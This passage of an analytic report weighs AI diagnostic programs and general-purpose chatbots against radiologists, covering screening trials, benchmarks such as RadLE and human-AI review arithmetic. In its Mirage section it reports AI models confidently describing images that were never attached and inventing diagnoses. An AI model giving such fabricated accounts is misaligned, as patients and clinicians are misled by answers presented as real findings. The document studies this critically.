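For every 1,000 women, the program would find about 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and recall 10 more women. That is between four and five false alarms for each extra cancer, which most people would probably consider worthwhile. Among women attending for the first time, the program recalled fewer women than the first reader (7.1% compared with 11.8%) and found at least as many cancers. Human readers like to compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which these women don't have. The program looks only at the current images, so the lack of earlier ones doesn't affect it.

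There are three reasons for caution. The first reader is a modest standard of comparison, and in some British services is a radiographer rather than a doctor. The program also got credit for flagging a woman even if it marked the wrong place. It flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers, but marked the exact site in only 58% of the women it flagged. Finally, Kelly and colleagues tested non-inferiority with a margin of five percentage points. The first reader raised false alarms in 4.8% of healthy women, so a program could have raised twice as many and still passed.

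The program did much worse when it was first deployed. Kelly and colleagues connected it to 12 London screening sites in late 2023, without using its output in anyone's care. In the first weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had chosen the thresholds using images from around 2016, and the clinics had since changed. In the older data, the program recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of scanner, compared with 6.3% for the same manufacturer's older model.

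The program still ranked women well, with an AUC of 0.98, but its recall thresholds no longer suited the images. After the team chose stricter thresholds, the recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at both. A jump in recalls is easy to notice, and the team spotted this one in about two weeks. If a new scanner had lowered the scores instead, the program would have recalled fewer women and missed more cancers, and the team might have needed years of follow-up to find out.

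### One program for 146 abdominal findings

Alibaba's abdominal CT model, DAMO RADAR, appeared in the journal *Science* on 18 September 2026. It checks 18 organs and other structures for 146 findings.

RADAR learned from radiologists' reports, but matching a whole scan to a whole report works badly in the abdomen. A scan has hundreds of slices, most of them showing normal tissue, and a small lesion gets lost among them. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) recounts how a developer, Zhang Jianpeng, watched radiologists at work and saw that they check one organ at a time. RADAR also works organ by organ. Software outlines each organ on the scan, and training then pairs the image of that organ with what the report says about it. Training used 15 million of these pairs, according to *RADAR*.

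The model learns from them to turn an organ's image and a piece of text into sets of numbers that are close together when the text fits the image. To look for a liver tumour, it compares the liver image with a phrase for "tumour present" and another for "tumour absent". The score depends on which phrase matches the image better.

RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on 39,160 examinations in internal testing. At eight outside hospitals, where the tests covered between 68 and 136 of the findings, it averaged about 0.895. The developers also tested it on 27,267 emergency CT scans for 17 common causes of acute abdominal pain, where it averaged 0.904. These drops are much smaller than the drop in Indiana for the copy of CheXNet. An average over so many findings can still hide some that the model detects poorly.

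The 26 radiologists compared with RADAR came from 14 institutions and read the scans of 300 patients. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that 11 of them were senior and 15 junior, and that only three, all senior, did better than the model. This is impressive across so many findings, and is the strongest result for premise 1 outside breast screening. In a hospital, though, the radiologists could also have used the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results.

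Alibaba released RADAR's code and weights, so outsiders could test it, which they could not do with Google's 2020 program. In *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could identify the type of a liver tumour, a harder task than detecting one. They used scans of 517 patients who had either one of several liver cancers or a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. When they took RADAR's highest-scoring tumour type as its answer, it was right 54.4% of the time. It labelled 129 of the 421 malignant tumours (31%) as haemangiomas, and a doctor who relied on those labels could delay the patients' cancer treatment.

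The test is somewhat unfair to RADAR, which scores each finding separately and was not trained to choose between them. It also accepts only one phase of a CT scan at a time. Radiologists compare several, because how a tumour takes up contrast dye over time helps identify its type. Yamagishi and colleagues had no radiologists read the same scans, so nobody knows how large the gap is. But a large part of a radiologist's job is working out what a lesion is, which the comparison with 26 radiologists did not test.

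Yamagishi and colleagues fixed much of the problem without changing RADAR itself, by training a simple classifier on its internal measurements from four phases. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the number of cancers labelled as haemangiomas fell from 129 to 5. Those measurements evidently contained a good deal of information about tumour types that RADAR's ordinary output did not use.

This kind of classifier, trained on one phase only, was right for 65.9% of 82 patients from another hospital, no better than unmodified RADAR at 72.0%. It mistook none of the 47 cancers for haemangiomas, but it called 14 of the 35 haemangiomas malignant. Adjusting it to the local patients raised its accuracy to 76.8%, but it then labelled six cancers as harmless, which the accuracy figure alone would not show.

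### Differences between patients

A program can be more accurate than radiologists on average but worse for some patients. The clearest example is in chest X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading model, tested on five public datasets from several countries, missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and also performed poorly for Black women specifically. The radiologists in the comparison had similar gaps, but the model's were consistently larger. The researchers could also predict patients' race from the model's internal data far more accurately than radiologists could judge it from the X-rays.

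Such gaps can arise when developers choose a single threshold for everyone. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes an experiment by Glocker and colleagues, who set the threshold so that 20% of healthy patients overall would get a false alarm. For Black patients, a measure combining detection and false alarms was then about 11% lower than the average across groups when the task was to find fluid around the lungs. For women, it was about 7% lower than average when the task was to recognise normal X-rays.

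In British breast screening, Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density when they tested Google's program. The evidence is thin for small groups, since only 21 women of mixed ethnicity in the study had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. They also excluded women with no later screening result, who may include some of the poorest. MASAI recorded no data on ethnicity, so it cannot show whether its overall result holds for each ethnic group.

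### X-rays, lung nodules and fractures

On mammograms, the best programs can now find more cancers than a single reader, and RADAR is better than most radiologists at spotting abdominal findings. For other common scans, how well a program compares depends mostly on who the human reader is. In the table of sensitivities, the first row is from *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a study of a condition in which a child's bowel folds into itself. The next three rows are from studies covered by a systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, and the last is from *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*.

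| Task | AI | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Folded bowel on children's X-rays | 81.7% | Three radiologists: 49.7% |
| Chest X-rays in an emergency department | 64.4% | Emergency physicians: 49.2%; expert radiologist: 83.9% |
| Fractures on X-rays in an emergency department | 87.5% | Emergency physicians: 87.5%; expert radiologist: 77.1% |
| Fractures on X-rays, checked against CT | 82% | Radiologist: 92% |
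| Lung nodules on CT | 80.2–89.2% | Two radiologists: 90.4–94.3% |

On chest X-rays, the same program was clearly better than the emergency physicians but clearly worse than the expert radiologist, so it could help at night but would be a poor replacement for a specialist. It detected only 40.4% of cases of consolidation, the filling of air spaces that is often a sign of pneumonia.

The program's large lead on the folded bowel is real, but it is on a task radiologists get little practice at, because the condition is hard to see on an X-ray and doctors usually diagnose it with ultrasound. One of the three radiologists also raised false alarms in 45% of the healthy children, compared with 18.3% for the program. The other two did so in 12.8% and 11%, though their differences from the program could be due to chance.

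For fractures, the program's apparent lead over the expert radiologist could also be due to chance. Where researchers used CT to confirm who had a fracture, the radiologist had higher sensitivity and a specificity of 88%, against the program's 69%. Programs that look for fractures on CT scans are even less sensitive. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools the studies of commercial products and finds a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 93%. Products for neck fractures, which can cause paralysis if missed, detected 75%.

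In a test on routine scans from 102 patients, two radiologists each detected lung nodules better than either of two commercial programs. The programs also marked 5 to 8 false spots per scan, compared with 2 to 4 for the radiologists. The radiologists tended to miss faint, hazy nodules, while the programs tended to miss nodules in scans that contained many, nodules near the centre of the chest, and even large masses that a person would be unlikely to overlook.

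Results also differ from one product to another. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compares two commercial programs on 1,707 chest X-rays from patients who also had a CT scan. One program found more fractures, nodules and fluid, and the other raised fewer false alarms for all three. Only 55% of the abnormalities on the CT scans were visible on the X-rays, so neither program could be expected to find them all.

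*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the plan for a Brazilian trial, reports that the trial's program detected 83% of tuberculosis cases when tested on outside X-rays, but also flagged 29% of people without the disease. A program with this accuracy could be useful where a cheap laboratory test can follow each flag, but a flag alone would be poor grounds for starting months of treatment.

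A program that matches doctors at the task it was built for may not match them at reading the whole image. The program that found 87.5% of fractures in the emergency department, as many as the physicians did, detected only 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions. Someone needs to check an injured elbow for all three, and an effusion, which is a build-up of fluid, can be the only visible sign of a subtle break.

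## How general-purpose AI models compare with radiologists

Radiologists report whatever they find on any kind of scan, but even RADAR reads only abdominal CT scans. To replace radiologists, a hospital would need many separate programs, and nobody would look for findings that those programs didn't cover. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have no fixed list of findings. A user can upload any kind of scan and ask any question about it.

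Some patients have begun to upload their scans to chatbots, which they can do at home without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

General-purpose AI models are large language models, which learn to predict text by training on large amounts of it. Another component converts an image into numbers, which the model processes along with the question to write an answer. Because developers train the model on a broad mix of images and text, they don't have to train it separately for each disease. But the training rewards a correct answer even if the model didn't get it from the image.

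### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, is the most direct comparison with radiologists. The first version tested four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models on 50 difficult cases. Each case was a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The lab tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases when Google released it in November 2025.

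| Reader | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming interface | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web interface | November 2025 | 51% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

People quote two scores for Gemini 3 Pro, 51% and 57%. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that both were marked the same way. The 51% comes from one run through a web interface. The 57% is the average of three runs (59%, 52% and 60%) with the model set to reason for longer. GPT-5's 30% also came from a web interface, so the 51% is the better comparison. With either score, the best AI result rose by more than 20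 percentage points in just over three months.

One of the cases Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed correctly was appendicitis. GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix and switched between several bowel diseases before choosing the wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described its swollen wall and ruled out similar-looking conditions.

Datta and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken the trainees is uncertain because the trainees' reported scores are inconsistent. The original paper also breaks down their scores by type of scan, giving 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays. These cannot average to the overall figure of 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average 56%. If the breakdown is right and the overall figure is wrong, Gemini 3 Pro had only drawn level with the trainees.

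RadLE is also very different from a radiologist's ordinary work, in ways that could make the models look either worse or better. Two radiologists picked the cases for their difficulty, so the models would probably do better on a normal day's scans. They also kept only cases with an unambiguous answer, which may favour human readers with similar training. On the other hand, a real CT examination contains hundreds of images, and in RadLE someone had already picked out the one that showed the disease. Every case also had a specific diagnosis, so the test could not measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy patient.

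A larger test of brain and nerve imaging had a similar result. In *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026), expert neuroradiologists answered 91.5% of 106 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with about 68% for GPT-5 and 70% for Gemini 2.5. Both models were more accurate than their predecessors and roughly as good as residents, doctors still training in the specialty. But they were not always more consistent than their predecessors when given the same question again.

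### Scoring confidence as well as accuracy

The first RadLE instructed models to output only a diagnosis, with no statement of uncertainty, so a model that was guessing looked the same as one that had recognised the disease. RadLE 2.0, from July 2026, allows "I don't know" and asks for a confidence rating from 0 to 4 with each answer. The lab ran 16 models on its 200 cases.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. For each case, a correct answer with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores 0. The maximum total is 2,000 points. If an X-ray shows a bone tumour and a model diagnoses an infection with full confidence, it loses 10 points instead of scoring 0 by abstaining.

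Whether a confident answer is worth giving depends on *p*, the chance that it is right. The expected score is

10 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is positive only if *p* is above 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 4 points on average by answering with full confidence. If a test counts only correct answers, the same guess can only help.

This scoring can rank a model with fewer correct diagnoses above one with more. On 200 cases, a model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A more cautious model that gets 110 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 60, scores 1,100 − 300 = 800.

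The radiologists scored 988.7 on this measure. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5's answers were more reliable. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. The models with freely available weights and those trained specifically for medicine did worst. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

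Claude Fable 5 trails the radiologists by about 231 points, the penalty for 23 fully confident mistakes. A model that made that many could close the gap by abstaining on those cases, without getting any more diagnoses right. The radiologists' lead therefore looks fragile, though recognising which 23 cases to skip may be harder than learning more radiology.

The size of the penalty is also a choice. RadLE 2.0 subtracts as much for a confident error as it adds for a correct diagnosis. If the penalty were four times as large, answering with full confidence would make sense only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The two imaginary models above would then score −2,000 and −100, so neither would be worth using without someone to catch the errors. A patient with a suspected tumour might want an even higher penalty, while a patient with no access to a doctor might accept a lower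 one.

### Answers without an image

A high score on a medical image test may not mean that a model can read images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with 200 questions about images that were not attached. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. On average, the models described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often use in such tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

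When the Stanford team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose heart tracings, skin photographs and other images that it had not been given, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or made no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common answers. A patient whose image failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard tests, three of them medical. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on average. Some of the tests are easy to guess, which makes this result less surprising. One radiology test consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 80% with the images would keep more than 60% of that score by guessing at random.

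In their next experiment, the researchers took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same source, it outscored every leading model and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so a model that beats radiologists on ReXVQA may have learned nothing about X-rays.

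Asadi and colleagues tried to isolate what models get from images by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without one, which removed about three quarters of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on a set of medical cases then fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. That is still far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the images were probably helping a good deal. GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing. Part of that drop may come from the method, since it keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute, and they do not claim that models never use images.

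Results from Spain's entrance exams for specialist training support a more moderate view. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested models on the January 2026 exams, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. The best setup answered 94.8% of all questions correctly. Compared with text-only questions, the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high on questions with an image, and about a ninth as high when the researchers withheld the image. A model that answers 95% of text-only questions correctly would therefore answer about 86% of image questions correctly with the image and 68% without it. The images clearly helped, but the model could often answer correctly without them.

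A missing image is easier to deal with than a model that has the image but relies on the text anyway. Hospital software can check that a file is attached before it asks for a diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues also describe a system for heart images that compares a model's answers with and without the image and rejects answers that don't change. The system eliminated invented images without reducing accuracy.

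### When the written history overrides the image

Mercor, a company that sells test data to AI developers, published two examples in June 2026. *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack* (Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. The researchers gave six models the case of a man with stomach discomfort after a spicy lunch, including his normal heart tracing, and ran each model five times. In all 30 runs, the models reported signs of a heart attack that were not there and recommended emergency treatment.

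The second case was a boy with a rash who had been hiking in a rural area. All 30 runs recommended the antibiotic for Lyme disease, although the photograph showed an infected insect bite. When the researchers provided only the photograph, 21 of 30 runs chose the correct treatment.

Mercor picked these cases because models fail on them, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The rash is also debatable, because the absence of a bull's-eye pattern was supposed to reveal the answer, but early Lyme disease often lacks that pattern. The 21 correct runs are still informative. When given only the photograph, four of the six models switched completely to the right treatment, so they could read it, and the patient's history had misled them. Radiologists use the history too, and it can also mislead them. But one purpose of a scan is to catch a referring doctor's mistaken first guess, and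 a model that relies this heavily on the history is poorly suited to that.

General-purpose models look much stronger when the image is only part of the evidence. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) tested ten models on the records of patients at a large public hospital in South Africa, including doctors' notes, laboratory results and scans. Panels of two specialists determined the correct diagnosis in 300 cases. Each model's diagnoses scored higher on average than those the ward doctors had recorded, both for accuracy and for the safety of the resulting treatment. GPT-5 Mini scored within 5% of the best model and cost about two cents a case.

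More senior specialists reviewed the 20 cases where the models and a panel disagreed most, and favoured the models. This strongly supports using general models in crowded hospitals with few specialists. It is weaker evidence for replacing radiologists, because the models also received the radiologists' written reports. Those reports raised the models' scores by only about 6%, but the notes and laboratory results may already have revealed many of the diagnoses. Three other AI models also did most of the marking, though the researchers calibrated them against the human panels.

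*ABRA* (2026) had ten AI models operate the software radiologists use to view scans, and it tested finding lesions separately from the other on-screen work. When the models were given a list of findings, they marked them almost perfectly, with GPT-5.4 scoring 0.98 out of 1. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, GPT-5.4 scored 0.03, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25. RadLE removes most of this search by giving models a single image that shows the abnormality.

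### Are the tests out of date?

People who expect AI to replace radiologists often reasonably object that studies like these test old models. GPT-5's 30% score on RadLE was out of date two months after the paper appeared. Bassett and colleagues published results in April 2026 for models they had run in October 2025. Even RadLE 2.0's results predate OpenAI's GPT-6 series. A hospital that rejected general-purpose models today because of the 2025 scores would be making a mistake.

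The objection is weaker against the findings about how models use images. Models that were current in June 2026 made errors on Mercor's cases, and Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes invented images more often than older ones. Medical knowledge is no longer the obstacle, at least on written exams. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September a medical model called Darwin correctly answered every question on MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions.

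The few imaging scores available for the GPT-6 series are mixed. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.95 for recognising pneumonia in children but 0.73 for chest X-ray findings in general. It scored 0.65 for checking the position of lines and tubes, while three other models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. These scores compare models with one another, so they don't show how close any model comes to a radiologist's performance.

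General models can also perform much worse than a specialised one. *MSK-LLaVA* (November 2026) describes a model trained on X-rays of bones and joints. The model's F1 score for fractures, the measure used for CheXNet, was 0.86 on X-rays from the developers' own source and 0.93 on outside ones. The seven models it was compared with scored between 0.24 and 0.48 on the first set and between 0.08 and 0.43 on the second. They included Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download. Models of that kind had also done poorly on RadLE 2.0. The best commercial models might narrow the gap considerably.

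### Will general models pass radiologists?

General-purpose AI models will probably soon match radiologists' raw accuracy on the RadLE benchmark, if one hasn't already. In August 2025, the best model scored 30% and the radiologists scored 83%. By July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was close to the radiologists on a new and larger set of cases. Because the cases changed, the two sets of scores can't be used to predict when a model will catch up. But Gemini 3 Pro was released in November 2025, and it would be surprising if its successors fell short for long.

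It is harder to say when general models will reliably abstain when they should. Most tests have rewarded accuracy alone, so a guess never lowers a model's score. Developers who train and choose models by those scores will get models that guess. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026) reports that making clinical language models larger raises their average accuracy but also the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence.

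Developers can reduce false answers by making models decline to answer more often. Meta nearly halved the rate at which Muse Spark 1.1 makes things up, mostly in this way. The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5, by contrast, answers more questions correctly than its predecessor but also gives more false answers, because it is more confident when it is wrong. Abstention could improve quickly once buyers demand it, and they can use RadLE 2.0 to compare products.

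Specialised medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to assess a mammogram it hasn't been shown. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with the mammogram removed or replaced by a blank image or an unrelated photograph, and offered "none of the above" as an answer. When asked how suspicious the mammogram was, two general models, InternVL and Qwen, usually chose "none of the above". MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, rarely did.

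For a hospital, a model's ability to flag its likely errors can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 scans right but reports full confidence in its 10 errors, while another gets only 80 right but flags all 20 of its errors as uncertain. If a radiologist correctly reads only the uncertain scans, 10 patients get a wrong diagnosis with the first model and none do with the second. Any plan to let AI clear the scans on which it reports high confidence depends on that confidence being reliable, and a model could be more accurate than radiologists without having reliable confidence.

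## Whether a human check still improves the result

Premise 2 of the argument from accuracy holds that a human check does not cut errors enough to be worthwhile. This can be true even when the reviewer is skilled, because anyone with the power to correct a program's wrong answers can also overturn its right ones. As the program improves, fewer of its answers need correcting, and the reviewer has more chances to introduce errors.

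### When review reduces errors

Suppose that a program gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but overturns a share *w* of the program's right answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 3% of right answers. For every 100 cases, the results are:

| Program's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
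|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.85 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.97 | 3.57 |

This reviewer helps a good deal when the program is wrong 20% of the time and does slight harm when it is wrong 5% of the time. The break-even point is about 7%. The condition can also be written as

*c* ÷ *w* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

To improve on a program that is wrong in 20% of cases, a reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold rises to 19 times at an error rate of 5% and 99 times at 1%. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who overrides a risk score.

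In practice, *c* and *w* will change as the program improves. Reviewers who have learned to trust it will probably overturn fewer right answers, which helps. But the errors that remain may be the ones people also find hard, which lowers *c*. A reviewer can rarely correct an error they would have made themselves. A slightly less accurate radiologist who makes different mistakes from the program may therefore be a better reviewer than the most accurate one, because they may catch more of its errors.

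The condition also treats all errors as equally bad and all cases as alike, which is a poor fit for screening. In the earlier example, the program flags 197 of 10,000 women, 149 of them (about 76%) wrongly, so almost any competent reviewer will reduce errors among those scans. It clears the other 9,803 and misses only 12 cancers. A reviewer of the cleared scans who caught 40% of those cancers would find about five, but would add more errors than they removed if they also recalled more than about five healthy women.

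Few people would accept that limit, because a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 50 times as bad, the reviewer could recall up to 240 healthy women and still do more good than harm. So a reviewer can benefit patients even while lowering a program's overall accuracy.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the same condition in a more general form and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts make it possible to work out *c* and *w*:

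| Task | AI alone | Clinician alone | Together | AI errors corrected (*c*) | Right AI answers overturned (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 59% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spine X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Bowel bleeding | 83% | 73% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Bowel inflammation | 81% | 78% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
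| Colorectal growths | 73% | 77% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three studies, which covered spine X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal growths. In all three, the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians' final answers were worse than the AI's.

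Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. For the knee scans, at least, their counts instead suggest that the radiologists failed to improve on the AI because they overruled it too often. They corrected 66% of its errors, a larger share than the endoscopists corrected for colorectal growths, but they also overturned 20% of its right answers, compared with 5% for the endoscopists.

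Errors shared by the clinician and the AI are also hard to catch. In the four studies where the clinicians did not improve on the AI, the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 1,082 cases, and the final answer was right in only 9 of them. In the study of colorectal growths, the final answer was right in 18% of such cases, perhaps because a second look sometimes helps.

Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real program. The other two tested real software on spine X-rays and colorectal growths, and both found a benefit from combining it with clinicians. That is encouraging for human review, but the spine study had only 12 images, and both programs performed worse than the clinicians.

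A much larger body of research shows a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

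Companies selling AI assistants usually care about the first result, but it has little bearing on premise 2. An assistant can make a doctor much better and still leave the doctor worse than the assistant alone. To test premise 2, researchers have to compare a doctor using the AI with the AI alone.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people were right about photographs of birds 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

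These experiments covered many kinds of tasks and participants, including online workers paid to classify pictures, so the averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. Comparing the human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone is also slightly biased against the pair, since the higher score may be partly luck. But the overall result is the same with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which yielded 420 eligible papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

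Premise 2 is therefore more likely to be true where premise 1 is true. If a program is clearly better than its reviewers, their corrections will often make its results worse, unless the hospital changes how reviewers work with the program.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

The most detailed radiology experiment on this question is reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2023. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read X-rays both with and without the AI's scores, and both with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart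 and the centre of the chest.

The AI, a model from 2019, had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its scores with the radiologists' own estimates would have had an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the AI's scores moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI was not given, brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' answers.

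The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI's scores helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the condition, but did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. It uses odds, so that a 20% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 4:

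log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's score is if the patient has the condition than if not. If the strength counted only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading, a radiologist who combined the information perfectly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. For example, a radiologist might think a patient has a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's score might be four times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If that evidence is all new, the chance should rise to 50%, but with the estimated weights it rises to only about 30%.

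The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI as an independent second opinion, although both judgments were based on the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight would only make it less helpful. If 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it, that score alone is evidence of disease. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow would expect a score above 30%, so the 30% should be mildly reassuring. In the experiment, radiologists who saw scores between 20% and 60% raised their own estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

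The result may not hold for every AI or every hospital. The reference standard was the opinion of experts who had the clinical history, which put the AI at a disadvantage. Radiologists who use the same program for years might learn how to weigh its scores. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies on three-dimensional mammograms, also found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists.

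The effect varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did improve with the AI's help. It would be hard for a hospital to choose these radiologists in advance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained. Self-knowledge may be a better guide. Agarwal and colleagues report that *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

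### When reviewers follow a wrong answer

The radiologists in Agarwal's study mostly relied too little on the AI. Other experiments have found the opposite error, automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Automation bias lowers *c* in the condition for useful review.

The best-known example in radiology is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which built trust, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

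| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

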